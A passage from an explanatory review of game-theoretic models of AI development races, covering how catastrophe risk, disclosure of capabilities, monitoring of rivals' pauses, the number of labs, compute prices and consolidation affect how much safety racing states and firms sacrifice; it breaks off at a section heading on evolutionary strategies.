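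Making a technology somewhat safer can also backfire. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster from each deployment is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind holds back. Above 20%, the leader holds back too, and the two deploy only a weaker version if they draw level. Research that reduced the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start taking a risk they had avoided. Further improvements would then reduce the danger, since both states would already be taking the most risk they could.

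These results may be too optimistic. When several equilibria are possible, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest risk of disaster, and nothing ensures that real states would reach it.

### Can a race become too urgent for restraint?

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan argues that a larger disaster would not deter racers at all. In his model, two states could each deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays for the project and wins the whole prize if the system is safe. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer the same disaster.

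Suppose the project costs 8, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and each state would lose 100 in a disaster. If the prize is worth V, deploying first yields 0.8V − 20 − 8 on average, and letting the rival deploy yields −20. The expected loss of 20 from a disaster is the same in both cases, so it does not affect the choice. Each state prefers to go first if the prize is worth more than 10.

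But deploying brings an average gain only if the prize is worth more than 35. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because a state in it deploys even though it expects to lose. With a prize of 20, a state loses an average of 12 if it goes first and loses 20 if it lets its rival go first. If the disaster were twice as bad, the region would stretch from 10 to 60.

The other models give a different answer because the racers have more to gain by holding back:

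| Model | Why would a racer hold back? | What does greater danger do? |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | Its rival would respond by racing | Makes pacing more attractive |
| Stafford and Trager | It would otherwise lose shared technology, or face a race | Makes the leader readier to share |
| Stafford and colleagues | It will understand the technology better later | Makes states wait or choose weaker versions |
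| *Strategic Preemption* | It has no reason to, since its rival will deploy anyway | Nothing, if only the size of the disaster grows |

Tan compares only deploying first with deploying second, so in his model somebody always deploys. He defends this by saying that the race is already under way and that a state should expect its rival to keep going. But if both states waited, neither would lose anything, instead of losing 12 on average. In the suicide region, a state that trusts its rival to wait should therefore wait too. This makes the game another stag hunt, and Tan's result applies when the states no longer trust each other to wait.

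A joint delay could also make the technology safer. In Tan's formula, doubling the time spent on safety research would raise an 80% chance of safety to 96%. With a prize of 20, the first state to deploy would then gain 7.2 on average instead of losing 12.

Tan's assumption is most plausible in the last days of a race, when a rival is about to deploy and there is no time to see what it does and respond, and much less plausible in a competition that lasts for years. The result also requires both states' systems to be equally dangerous. Otherwise the Saviour's Trap applies. A state that thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70% would deploy first even if winning were worth nothing, and a larger potential disaster would make it more eager to do so.

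Tan's remedies change what the racers stand to win or lose. If the loser in the example received about 42% of the prize, neither state would want to go first until deployment benefited the two together. A penalty for an unsafe system would have the same effect, but it would have to be 200, twice each state's loss from the disaster. Tan wants developers to deposit the money in advance, since nobody could collect it after a catastrophe. He accepts that no company or government could afford the full amount, but expects smaller deposits to discourage some unsafe deployments.

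## Does knowing more about rivals make a race safer?

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race they modelled became more dangerous when teams learned about one another. In Tan's suicide region, by contrast, two states would both hold back if each could be sure that the other would, which suggests that openness would help.

These results concern different kinds of information. Learning how capable a rival is can easily make a race more dangerous, because a team can then work out how much it would gain by cutting safety. A race usually becomes safer, though, when a team learns that its rival has stopped, because the team then knows that its own restraint will not be wasted.

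### What if teams know how capable they are?

In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model described earlier, nobody knows any team's capability. Suppose instead that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. It then chooses a safety level of

s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

Stronger teams are safer because they will probably win anyway, so cutting safety mostly adds risk. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety is half its capability. If the highest possible capability, µ, is 1.5, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety of only 0.75, the same level every team chose when none of them knew any team's capability, including its own.

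If everyone knows everyone's capability, what matters is how far the leader is ahead. Call this margin Δ. The second team can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's, so a win is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake if the leader's safety is at most

s = Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1,

and this is the level the leader chooses. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4. The second team would have to go below 0.2 to win, and winning at 0.2 is worth no more to it than losing to a leader with a safety of 0.4.

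The table gives the risk of disaster with two teams.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1.5, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 3, e = 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities. A team that doesn't know its own capability has to allow for the chance that it is strong and would win without taking risks. If it knew it was weak, it would seldom expect to win, so it would have little to lose by being reckless.

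The second row shows how cutting safety can spread from weaker teams to stronger ones. If both teams were completely safe, a team in the weaker half would gain by cutting its safety. A stronger team would then risk losing to a reckless rival, so it would cut its safety too. In the end, each chooses a safety level equal to two-thirds of its capability. Reducing enmity does little to prevent this. When each team knows only its own capability, the risk would still be about 33% even if enmity were barely above zero.

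If both capabilities were public, the risk would instead fall almost to zero, because a team that can see it is well behind has little reason to try to catch up with a rival it doesn't mind losing to. This is why openness about capabilities helps in the second row.

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous in the third row, where capability matters more. When capabilities are private, the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak, and doubling µ makes this about a quarter as likely. When capabilities are public, the teams only need to be close in capability for the winner to be dangerous, and doubling µ halves the chance of that.

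Extra teams can make a race with private capabilities safer for the same reason. Each team takes less care when it has more rivals, but the winner is also less likely to be weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 33% to 58%. With a µ of 5, the same change lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. If capabilities are public, or nobody knows any of them, adding teams never lowers the risk.

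Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when enmity is low and capability matters little, and to keep it private otherwise. They admit that secrecy may make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement, so a policy that makes an unrestrained race less dangerous might also make the race harder to end.

### When luck matters

A close race is especially dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model because the highest score always wins, so the slightest cut in safety can decide it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a version of the model with two states. A state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability

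1/(1 + e^(−md)),

where the e in this formula is the mathematical constant, not enmity. The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. At an m of 0, the race is a coin toss. At an m of 6, a state that is 0.2 ahead wins 77% of the time. As m grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues'. Roussel and colleagues use the same formula with 1/σ in place of m, so the σ of 0.1 in their calculations is an m of 10.

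Emery-Xu and colleagues find that ignorance is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability. But whether public or private capabilities are safer now depends on decisiveness (m). In their main example, with a µ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public capabilities are safer if m is below 6 and private ones if it is above 6.

In this model, two states that know they are evenly matched each choose a safety level of 2/m divided by their enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, safety is 0.22 when m is 10 and 0.44 when m is 5, and the states are completely safe once m falls to about 2.2. Close rivals therefore become much less dangerous as m falls and luck matters more. When capabilities are private, most of the danger comes from states that know they are weak, and they become careful more slowly as m falls.

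Disclosure therefore helps if it mostly reveals wide gaps between rivals, or if the research is so uncertain that cutting corners would not help much. It does harm if it shows two states that they are nearly level and a small advantage would decide the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk, as they might if both states carry out dangerous tests. The race is then more dangerous whatever the states know, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. In the first row of the table, the risk without any information would rise from 25% to 62.5% if the two sides' precautions counted equally.

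### Do past races fit?

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases:

- **Large gap, private capabilities.** In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind and built intercontinental missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.
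- **Large gap, public capabilities.** Most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of racing.
- **Small gap, public capabilities.** The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. The United States, which had not been in a hurry, speeded up and launched its own four months later.
- **Small gap, private capabilities.** South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990, and no rival raced to match it.

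The cases are only loosely related to the model. The missile race began with a false boast, whereas states in the model may lack information but never receive false information. Building many missiles is also different from building them carelessly, and a satellite launch did not risk a shared disaster. It is hard to see South Africa as close behind a nuclear superpower. In an August 2023 draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues read the missile case differently, saying that Soviet leaders built slowly because they knew they were ahead. The missile case is therefore a weak test of the model, since it can support either reading.

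The atomic bomb is a better example of how decisiveness can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the American government to forecast when it could have a bomb. The government greatly increased its spending. In 1945 it went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller and his colleagues still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, despite reassuring calculations.

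If AI follows the same path, openness about capabilities would help early in the race and do harm near the end. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against believing hype about rapid progress in language models, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Many people now expect it within a decade. If the race has also become more decisive, the case for publishing capabilities is weaker than it was, but nobody has measured m for AI.

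### What if firms can see each other stop?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask how much of the difficulty arises because firms cannot see or trust what their rivals do.

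In the model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. Profits and the hazard work much as they do in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, except that the hazard disappears once both firms have stopped. The model has no safety research that could catch up with the firms, so the question is how far they will go.

Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that the leading firm's final position must lie between two limits:

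- **The ceiling** is the point at which a firm that is level with its rival, and believes the rival is about to stop, would stop too. Here the hazard has risen as high as the rate at which the firm's profits would grow if it advanced alone.
- **The floor** is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting line.

A firm stops at the ceiling because it can count on its rival to stop immediately afterwards, and stopping together is better than racing on. The rival will stop because it has no reason to go on alone. The firms don't need an agreement, because each sees the other stop and understands the other's interests. The argument also works with more than two firms.

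This still leaves a lot of danger. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where two firms compete for shares of a growing market, the hazard starts at 0.2 per year and keeps increasing.

| Where the leading firm stops | Years from the start | Chance of a disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Where both would be best off stopping together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.9 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.5 | 78% |

Stopping together after one year would be best for both firms, but neither can rely on it, because if one stopped then, the other would keep going and take more of the market. This example has an equilibrium in which both continue to the ceiling. Perfect information about restraint prevents an endless race, but it doesn't make the firms stop when they would both like to.

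The ceiling also depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. If their existing systems remained dangerous, a firm deciding whether to stop would care about how fast the hazard was growing rather than how high it was, so a severe but constant hazard would not stop the race. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every point would even prolong the race, because firms would have less of a future to protect.

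Fudenberg and Koh add that if firms could restart, the threat of restarting might lead them to go past the ceiling or help them stop well before it.

### What if the news arrives late?

If one firm stops, its rival may not find out for some time. Until the rival does, the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger continues.

To show how long a delay the firms can tolerate, take the rates used earlier for pacing (30% for a firm's own progress, 20% for its rival's and 20% for discounting). Suppose the hazard is 40% a year for as long as either firm keeps going. The firms are already past the ceiling, so each wants to stop if the other does. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these payoffs, as multiples of current yearly profit:

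- 5 if both stop now
- 2 if both race until a disaster happens
- 1.25 for a firm that stops while its rival never does.

If a firm stops first and its rival will stop on finding out, the firm's payoff depends on the average delay before the rival finds out. The payoff is 3.3 for an average delay of one year, 2 for five years, and less than 2 for longer delays. When the average delay is more than five years, a firm that expects its rival to keep racing until it sees proof of a stop will therefore race too. Both firms racing forever is then an equilibrium, and it makes a disaster certain. Stopping together is still an equilibrium, but each firm would have to expect the other to stop.

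With shorter delays, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather stop second. With a delay of one year, a firm whose rival has just stopped gets 4.6 by continuing until the news arrives, while the rival gets 3.3. Both may therefore continue past the ceiling, each hoping that the other will stop first. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the delay is short enough, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to it, because stopping second brings little advantage if the rival finds out quickly.

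Greater danger makes delays easier to tolerate. If the hazard were 100% a year, the limit in the example would be 15 years instead of five, because racing forever would be worth much less.

### What if the rival might never stop?

So far, each firm has been certain that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival might be "crazy", meaning that it will never stop, whatever happens. The rival's reason for not stopping doesn't affect the results, so a rival that thinks the technology is harmless would have the same effect.

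There are three zones of trust. If the average delay in the example is four years, they are:

- **Low trust.** If each firm thinks the other is less than 45% likely to be rational, neither ever stops, even if both are in fact rational.
- **Medium trust.** Between 45% and 84%, rational firms may stop together at once, or may race forever. Neither will stop first on its own initiative.
- **High trust.** Above 84%, a firm would rather stop first than race forever. Two rational firms might still both hold out, but the chance falls quickly as trust rises. At 95% trust, it is at most about 8%.

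Even if each firm would immediately see the other stop, detection cannot entirely replace trust. In the example, both firms still race forever if each thinks the other is less than 20% likely to be rational.

Faster detection can also make things worse. Suppose the firms expect each other to stop today, and each thinks the other is 50% likely to be rational. A firm can stop today and risk being the only one to do so, or keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. The table compares these two plans with a third, in which a firm stops first while its rival waits for proof. Racing forever is always worth 2.

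| Average delay | Stop together as expected | Wait for proof | Stop first | What happens? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 3.13 | 3.05 | 1.70 | Rational firms stop together, or race forever |
| 2 years | 3.13 | 3.19 | 1.97 | Both race forever |
| 1 year | 3.13 | 3.31 | 2.29 | It pays to stop first |

If proof that a rival has stopped takes four years to arrive, a firm does better to stop as expected than to wait for it. If it waited and the rival really had stopped, the firm would go on creating danger for years before it found out. With a two-year delay, it would create less danger in the meantime, and waiting becomes the better plan. But if both firms wait, neither stops, so neither ever sees proof. Stopping first is still not worth the risk, so the race continues until it ends in disaster.

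With a one-year delay, stopping first is worthwhile because a rational rival will follow soon enough. One firm can then lead and the other follow, but this doesn't bring back the simultaneous stop, since each firm would still prefer to wait for proof. Two rational firms might still both hold out, but the chance of this is now at most 32%.

These limits come from invented rates, and the harmful range in the example is narrow, from about 1.9 to 2.7 years. Still, a modest improvement in monitoring could make the firms unwilling to stop together without making either willing to stop first. Governments that want better monitoring would have more reason to aim for a large improvement, or to combine a smaller one with measures that raise trust.

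### Which disclosures do these results concern?

"Transparency" can refer to any of the following kinds of information, and they have different effects.

| What a racer learns | Source | Effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Its own capability | Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues | Raises it or leaves it unchanged |
| Its rival's capability too | Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues | Lowers it if luck matters a lot, or if enmity is low and capability matters little; can raise it otherwise |
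| That its rival has stopped | Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Usually lowers it, but somewhat faster news can raise it when trust is limited |
| That its rival has sped up | Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Lowers it by making it harder to break the pace in secret |
| Its rival's discoveries | Stafford and Trager | Lowers it if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large |

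Sharing discoveries, as in Stafford and Trager's bargain, changes what a rival can do as well as what it knows. Publishing all research findings does the same for every competitor at once.

In practice, one disclosure may contain several kinds of information. If a company publishes test results for an unreleased model, its rivals learn how capable the model is and also that the company has not paused. An outside inspector could report one without the other. To support a pause, the inspector would need to confirm that a data centre had stopped training new models, but would not have to reveal how good the existing ones were.

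## Do more competitors, or richer ones, raise the risk?

Inspectors could monitor three developers more easily than thirty, but the number of developers also affects how hard they race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous. However, the teams in that model have no budgets, so it can't show what happens when developers get more computing power, or when two of them merge and pool their resources.

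### Speed and safety from the same budget

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm that puts more into speed is more likely to reach AGI first, but has less left for safety. An unsafe system may cause "doom", which hurts every firm, no matter which one built the system.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes AGI arrive sooner and more likely to cause doom when it arrives. The pool might be fixed because factories can make only so many advanced chips a year. If one firm owned the whole pool, the only benefit of speed would be getting AGI sooner. With several firms, speed also helps each one beat the others, so each spends a larger share of its resources on speed.

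They also identify a critical number of firms below which a firm can expect to gain from the arrival of AGI. Above that number, firms expect to lose but race anyway. In a made-up example, AGI is worth 100 to the firm that wins safely, each firm is equally likely to win, and doom means a loss of 20 for every firm. With two firms and a 30% risk of doom, each firm expects 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 20 = 29. With five firms and a 60% risk, each expects 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 20 = −4. All five would be better off if nobody raced, but a firm that drops out alone gives up its chance of winning and still faces the 60% risk of doom, so it expects −12. Dziuda says in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

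This is the same trap as the suicide region in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, but here the number of firms causes it. The trap would also explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of doom if there are fewer firms than the critical number, and raises it if there are more. The likely reason is that a firm deciding how much to hurry compares winning now with staying in the race, and extra resources bring the end of the race closer. If firms expect to gain from that end, staying in becomes more attractive, so each firm can be more careful. If they expect to lose from it, staying in becomes less attractive, and firms hurry because winning quickly is the only way to avoid that loss.

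A tax on chips could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. But the critical number of firms depends on how much they value winning and how dangerous AGI would be. Nobody has measured either, so a government could easily subsidise an industry that already has more firms than the critical number.

### A race between three labs, with numbers

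Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models such a race numerically, assuming that a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab splits its computing power between serving customers, safety research (fixed at 5%) and capability research.

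Slowing down has a benefit and a cost. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more when it reaches each level of capability. But it also spends more months exposed to the dangers of the systems it already has. In the baseline the benefit is larger, so each month of delay reduces the total hazard of the takeoff period. (Hazards add up over time. A total of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe.)

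A lab accepts another month of delay if this reduction is large enough to make up for what the delay costs it. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. If one rule sets the pace for all N labs, the hurdle is just the monthly discount rate, r, because everyone's profits arrive a month later and nobody gains on anybody else. If the labs race, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here π is the commercial prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain, and κ is how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. The discount rate, r, is multiplied by N because each lab bears only one Nth of the hazard its speed adds, so a delay must reduce the hazard N times as much to be worthwhile for the lab. The other term is a lab's gain from getting ahead of its rivals. With three labs, an r of 0.25%, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

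The table uses Gan's formulas to show what happens when either motive for racing disappears.

| | Hurdle for a month's delay | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each bears all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They race, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
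| A common rule sets the pace | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The risk under a common rule would be about 4% if every lab also put 25% of its computing power into safety.

The common rule almost stops capability research because halving a lab's research delays it by only about four months. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so even 0.06% of it becomes a large amount after several years. Under a milder rule that may delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the risk is still 47%.

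The two motives strengthen each other. A lab that bears only a third of the hazard it adds gives every gain from speed, including winning the prize, three times as much weight relative to that hazard. So the contest for the prize accounts for 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it first, but only 39% if he removes the other motive first.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 69% of the gap when it is counted first and 20% when it is counted second. Averaged over the two orders, the shared hazard explains more than half of the gap. But Gan again sets the strength of the contest so that labs choose 50% research, and with less danger to hold them back, labs reach that speed in a weaker contest. His formulas imply that a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by only about 1.1 in this scenario, compared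 with 2.5 in the baseline. So the contest explains less partly because Gan's method makes it weaker. If a head start mattered as much as in the baseline, labs would have reason to go faster than 50%.

### How much does one more lab matter?

In Gan's baseline, two labs would put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four or five labs would put in all the computing power not reserved for safety and face an 81% chance. A single lab would behave as if under the common rule, because it would have nobody to overtake and would bear the whole hazard.

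In Gan's model, unlike Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues', each new lab brings its own computing power. Gan also assumes that the number of labs doesn't change the total hazard at a given speed, which isolates the effect of more labs on incentives. If each lab instead adds its own danger, adding labs does not always make each one go faster, because each has a smaller chance of winning. The total risk still rises with every lab added, at least in the cases Gan calculates, which have up to five labs.

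### Why one careful lab achieves little

If one of the three labs alone cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Most of that drop comes from the careful lab's cut to its own third of the hazard, since the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if its rivals had not reacted.

The careful lab is also worse off as a result. The table shows each lab's expected payoff, on a scale where a lab that survives without winning the prize gets 1 (before discounting).

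| | The careful lab | Each rival |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| One lab slows down alone | 0.38 | 1.01 |
| A common rule for all | 1.58 | 1.58 |

These payoffs follow from Gan's formulas. Slowing down alone cuts the lab's chance of winning the prize from one in three to about one in eighty and leaves its rivals more than twice as well off. A rule that slowed every lab would more than triple each lab's expected payoff, but no lab would keep to that pace voluntarily.

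Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about acting alone. In their model, a firm that can convincingly commit to being slower and safer should lead its competitors to slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. This makes sense if losing to a careful rival is less bad than losing to a reckless one. In Gan's model, a rival's caution makes everybody safer, but it affects what a lab gains from its own speed only through the lab's odds of winning. The lab slows down a little if the prize is large compared with the rest of its business, and speeds up if the prize is small. Gan's baseline lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, so rivals do not react to a small act of restraint.

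### What if every lab published its findings?

Gan finds that if each lab immediately published all its capability findings, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule even without the rule. No lab could get ahead, so none would race for the prize. Each discovery would also move every lab forward, so a lab would consider the hazard its research adds across the whole industry, which the common rule also accounts for.

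Publishing all research promptly is a stronger remedy than taking speed out of the contest while research stays private, which leaves a 12% chance of catastrophe. It is also very hard to enforce. A lab that publishes late keeps its lead in the meantime, and one that withholds some research has a reason to speed up again. Somebody would therefore need to check that the labs were publishing everything, and the labs would be most tempted to hide their most valuable discoveries. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would see the published findings. Even if American labs no longer had a reason to race one another, their government might still worry about a country that used their findings without publishing its own.

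### Would safety audits slow the race?

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to internal safety controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast they may develop AI. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because a company would gain as much from speeding up as before.

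The audits could still reduce the danger by making labs put more effort into safety. In the model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The labs also respond to the extra safety by going faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same speed, the risk would fall to 63%. But the labs would raise their research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, which would bring the risk to 66%.

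A fall from 75% to 54% is still worthwhile, though 54% is far above 6%. Gan's conclusion also depends on the auditors having no power to block releases. An auditor who could hold back a dangerous model would in effect limit speed, but the accord sets no penalties. Gan adds that writing the accord's four commitments into law would make them binding but still let each company choose its own pace.

### How far to trust the percentages

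Gan describes the numbers as an illustrative scenario rather than estimates. The most important ones come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: three companies, an 18-month takeoff, a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and a 40% chance if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. These are judgments, and nobody has observed a takeoff to check them against.

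The method also breaks down under some other judgments. No strength of contest would lead the labs to choose 50% research if

- the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months
- the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%
- the system of risk caps would leave a risk above about 49%
- more than about 79% of the hazard comes from having powerful systems in use, rather than from training new ones.

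The labs would still race. With a takeoff of 9 or 12 months and the same contest as in the baseline, they would race even harder, at 95%. When the danger is low, discounting and the shared hazard are enough to push them past 50%, so the contest is not needed to explain why they go that far. The 12% limit matters because surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although these are not estimates for a full-speed takeoff.

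The benefit of slowing down also depends entirely on safety research. If the labs learned nothing from it, each extra month would only prolong the danger, and they would not slow down even under a common rule. The results change much less when Gan doubles the length of the takeoff to 36 months. The contest then explains an average of 69% of the gap instead of 65%, and the risk under a common rule is about 4% instead of 6%.

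### Should computing power be cheap or expensive?

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask how the price of computing power affects safety. Their answer depends less on the number of developers than on the technology. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total performance. If a developer spends X_p on performance and X_s on safety, its performance is

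p = B·X_p^β

and its safety is

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ).

Here s is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so an s of 3 means a 75% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive each kind of research is, and α and β how quickly each improves with more computing power. The key parameter, θ, measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer quadruples its spending on everything. If θ is 0, the odds of avoiding a disaster double. If θ is 2, they halve, because safety research has not kept up with the system's capability. In general, more computing power for both purposes reduces safety when θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues find that, under the same condition, a higher price for everyone makes a race between two identical developers safer. When θ is less than α/β, it makes the race more dangerous.

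It is hard to say which side of the line AI falls on. Jensen and colleagues mention a study in which language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they got larger. This is weak evidence about whether a much more capable system would be harder to control.

A government could also help only some developers. The subsidies in the model are discounts on computing power, which the developer may spend as it likes, so part of the money can go into speed. Jensen and colleagues find several cases where the obvious choice is wrong:

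- **One favourite.** A large enough discount for a single developer makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the others can't compete and the favourite can concentrate on safety. But a small discount can make the race more dangerous. The result also assumes that the developer gains nothing from performance beyond what it needs to win.
- **The stronger or the weaker developer.** If capability makes safety much harder (a high θ), helping the stronger one is better, because a close race leads both to cut corners. At a low θ, it can be better to help the weaker one, which might otherwise neglect safety to keep up. If θ is very high, the best choice is often to help neither.
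- **The more careful developer.** Helping the developer that thinks safety is harder to achieve is reliably better only if its rival is far too optimistic and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the developers differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to help the less worried one. The less worried developer reacts more strongly to competition, so a lead makes it safer, while the other will not cut many corners to catch up.

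Jensen and colleagues reached these results by solving the model for many combinations of parameters, not by proof. To apply the results, a government would need to know θ and each company's beliefs, so they are more useful as a warning against simple rules than as a guide to which company deserves support.

### The case for fewer developers, and its costs

All three models can be used to argue for consolidation. In Gan's model, a merger that cut the number of labs from three to two would reduce the risk from 75% to 53%. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, fewer firms would put more of a fixed pool into safety. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a heavily subsidised favourite could be almost completely safe.

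But a firm without rivals may still take large risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a race goes at least as far as a monopolist would, and in the example described earlier, the monopolist's stopping point carried a 44% chance of disaster. A profit-seeking monopolist has no reason to count the harm to people outside the firm. Mergers within one country also would not end the race with other countries, and might turn a race between companies into one between two national champions.

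Competition doesn't always lead to haste either. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (*AI Safety and Competition*, 2026) find that it can produce a race to the bottom, especially when the firms' technologies are similar, but can also lead firms to enter the market too late. A firm may prefer to wait and learn from what happens when its rivals try a risky technology. Where late entry is the main problem, firms don't need a merger to slow them down.

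Consolidation also concentrates power. A government that depended on one company for advanced AI would find it hard to discipline or replace that company, and the few people in charge of it could become very powerful. Forethought's *Our research*, an overview of one research group's work, advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. They can't do that if they have encouraged the providers to merge into one. Customers would probably pay more as well. Gan's model doesn't include prices or demand, so the lower risk it gives for two labs doesn't account for this cost.

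A slow public project might reduce the risk without removing any competitors. UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a government-backed developer that put safety first could make private firms more cautious, even though it would add a competitor. A common rule would also keep every company in business, and in Gan's model, even the version of the rule that allows only a 12-month delay leaves less risk (47%) than a merger that reduces three labs to two.

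However, a rule that companies help to write may serve mainly to protect them. Fudenberg and Koh cite the critics Doctorow and Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could have this effect. Agreements on pace also require competitors to talk to each other, which competition law exists partly to prevent. Gan notes a law firm's warning that even the regular meetings planned under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns. He suggests treating agreements about the pace of research differently from agreements about prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

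It is hard to tell from a company's support for regulation whether it wants safety or protection from competition. Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety, but a company that wanted to keep out newcomers would call for rules too. The content of the proposal is a better guide. A limit on how fast the most advanced developers may go burdens the leading companies most, while an expensive licence for every developer is one they can easily afford and could stop a smaller rival from starting.

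## Which behaviour spreads when developers copy success?

In the models so far, each racer works out what its rivals will do and picks its best reply. Companies may do something simpler and copy whoever is doing well. Evolutionary game theory studies which behaviours spread as a result. The theory began in biology, where a behaviour spreads because animals that show it leave more offspring, whereas among companies it spreads by imitation.

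The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts applied this idea to AI races in *To regulate or not*, a 2019 preprint that became a journal article in 2020. Their model has a population of 100 developers, each with a fixed strategy. The developers race in pairs and collect payoffs. From time to time, one developer compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

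1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how much more the other earned and β is how strongly developers respond to success. With a β of 0.1, a developer copies another that earned the same half the time, one that earned 20 more 88% of the time, and one that earned 20 less 12% of the time. Now and then, a developer also tries a strategy at random. In the long run, the population spends most of its time using whichever strategy takes over most easily. Nobody has to calculate an equilibrium.

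### Three strategies

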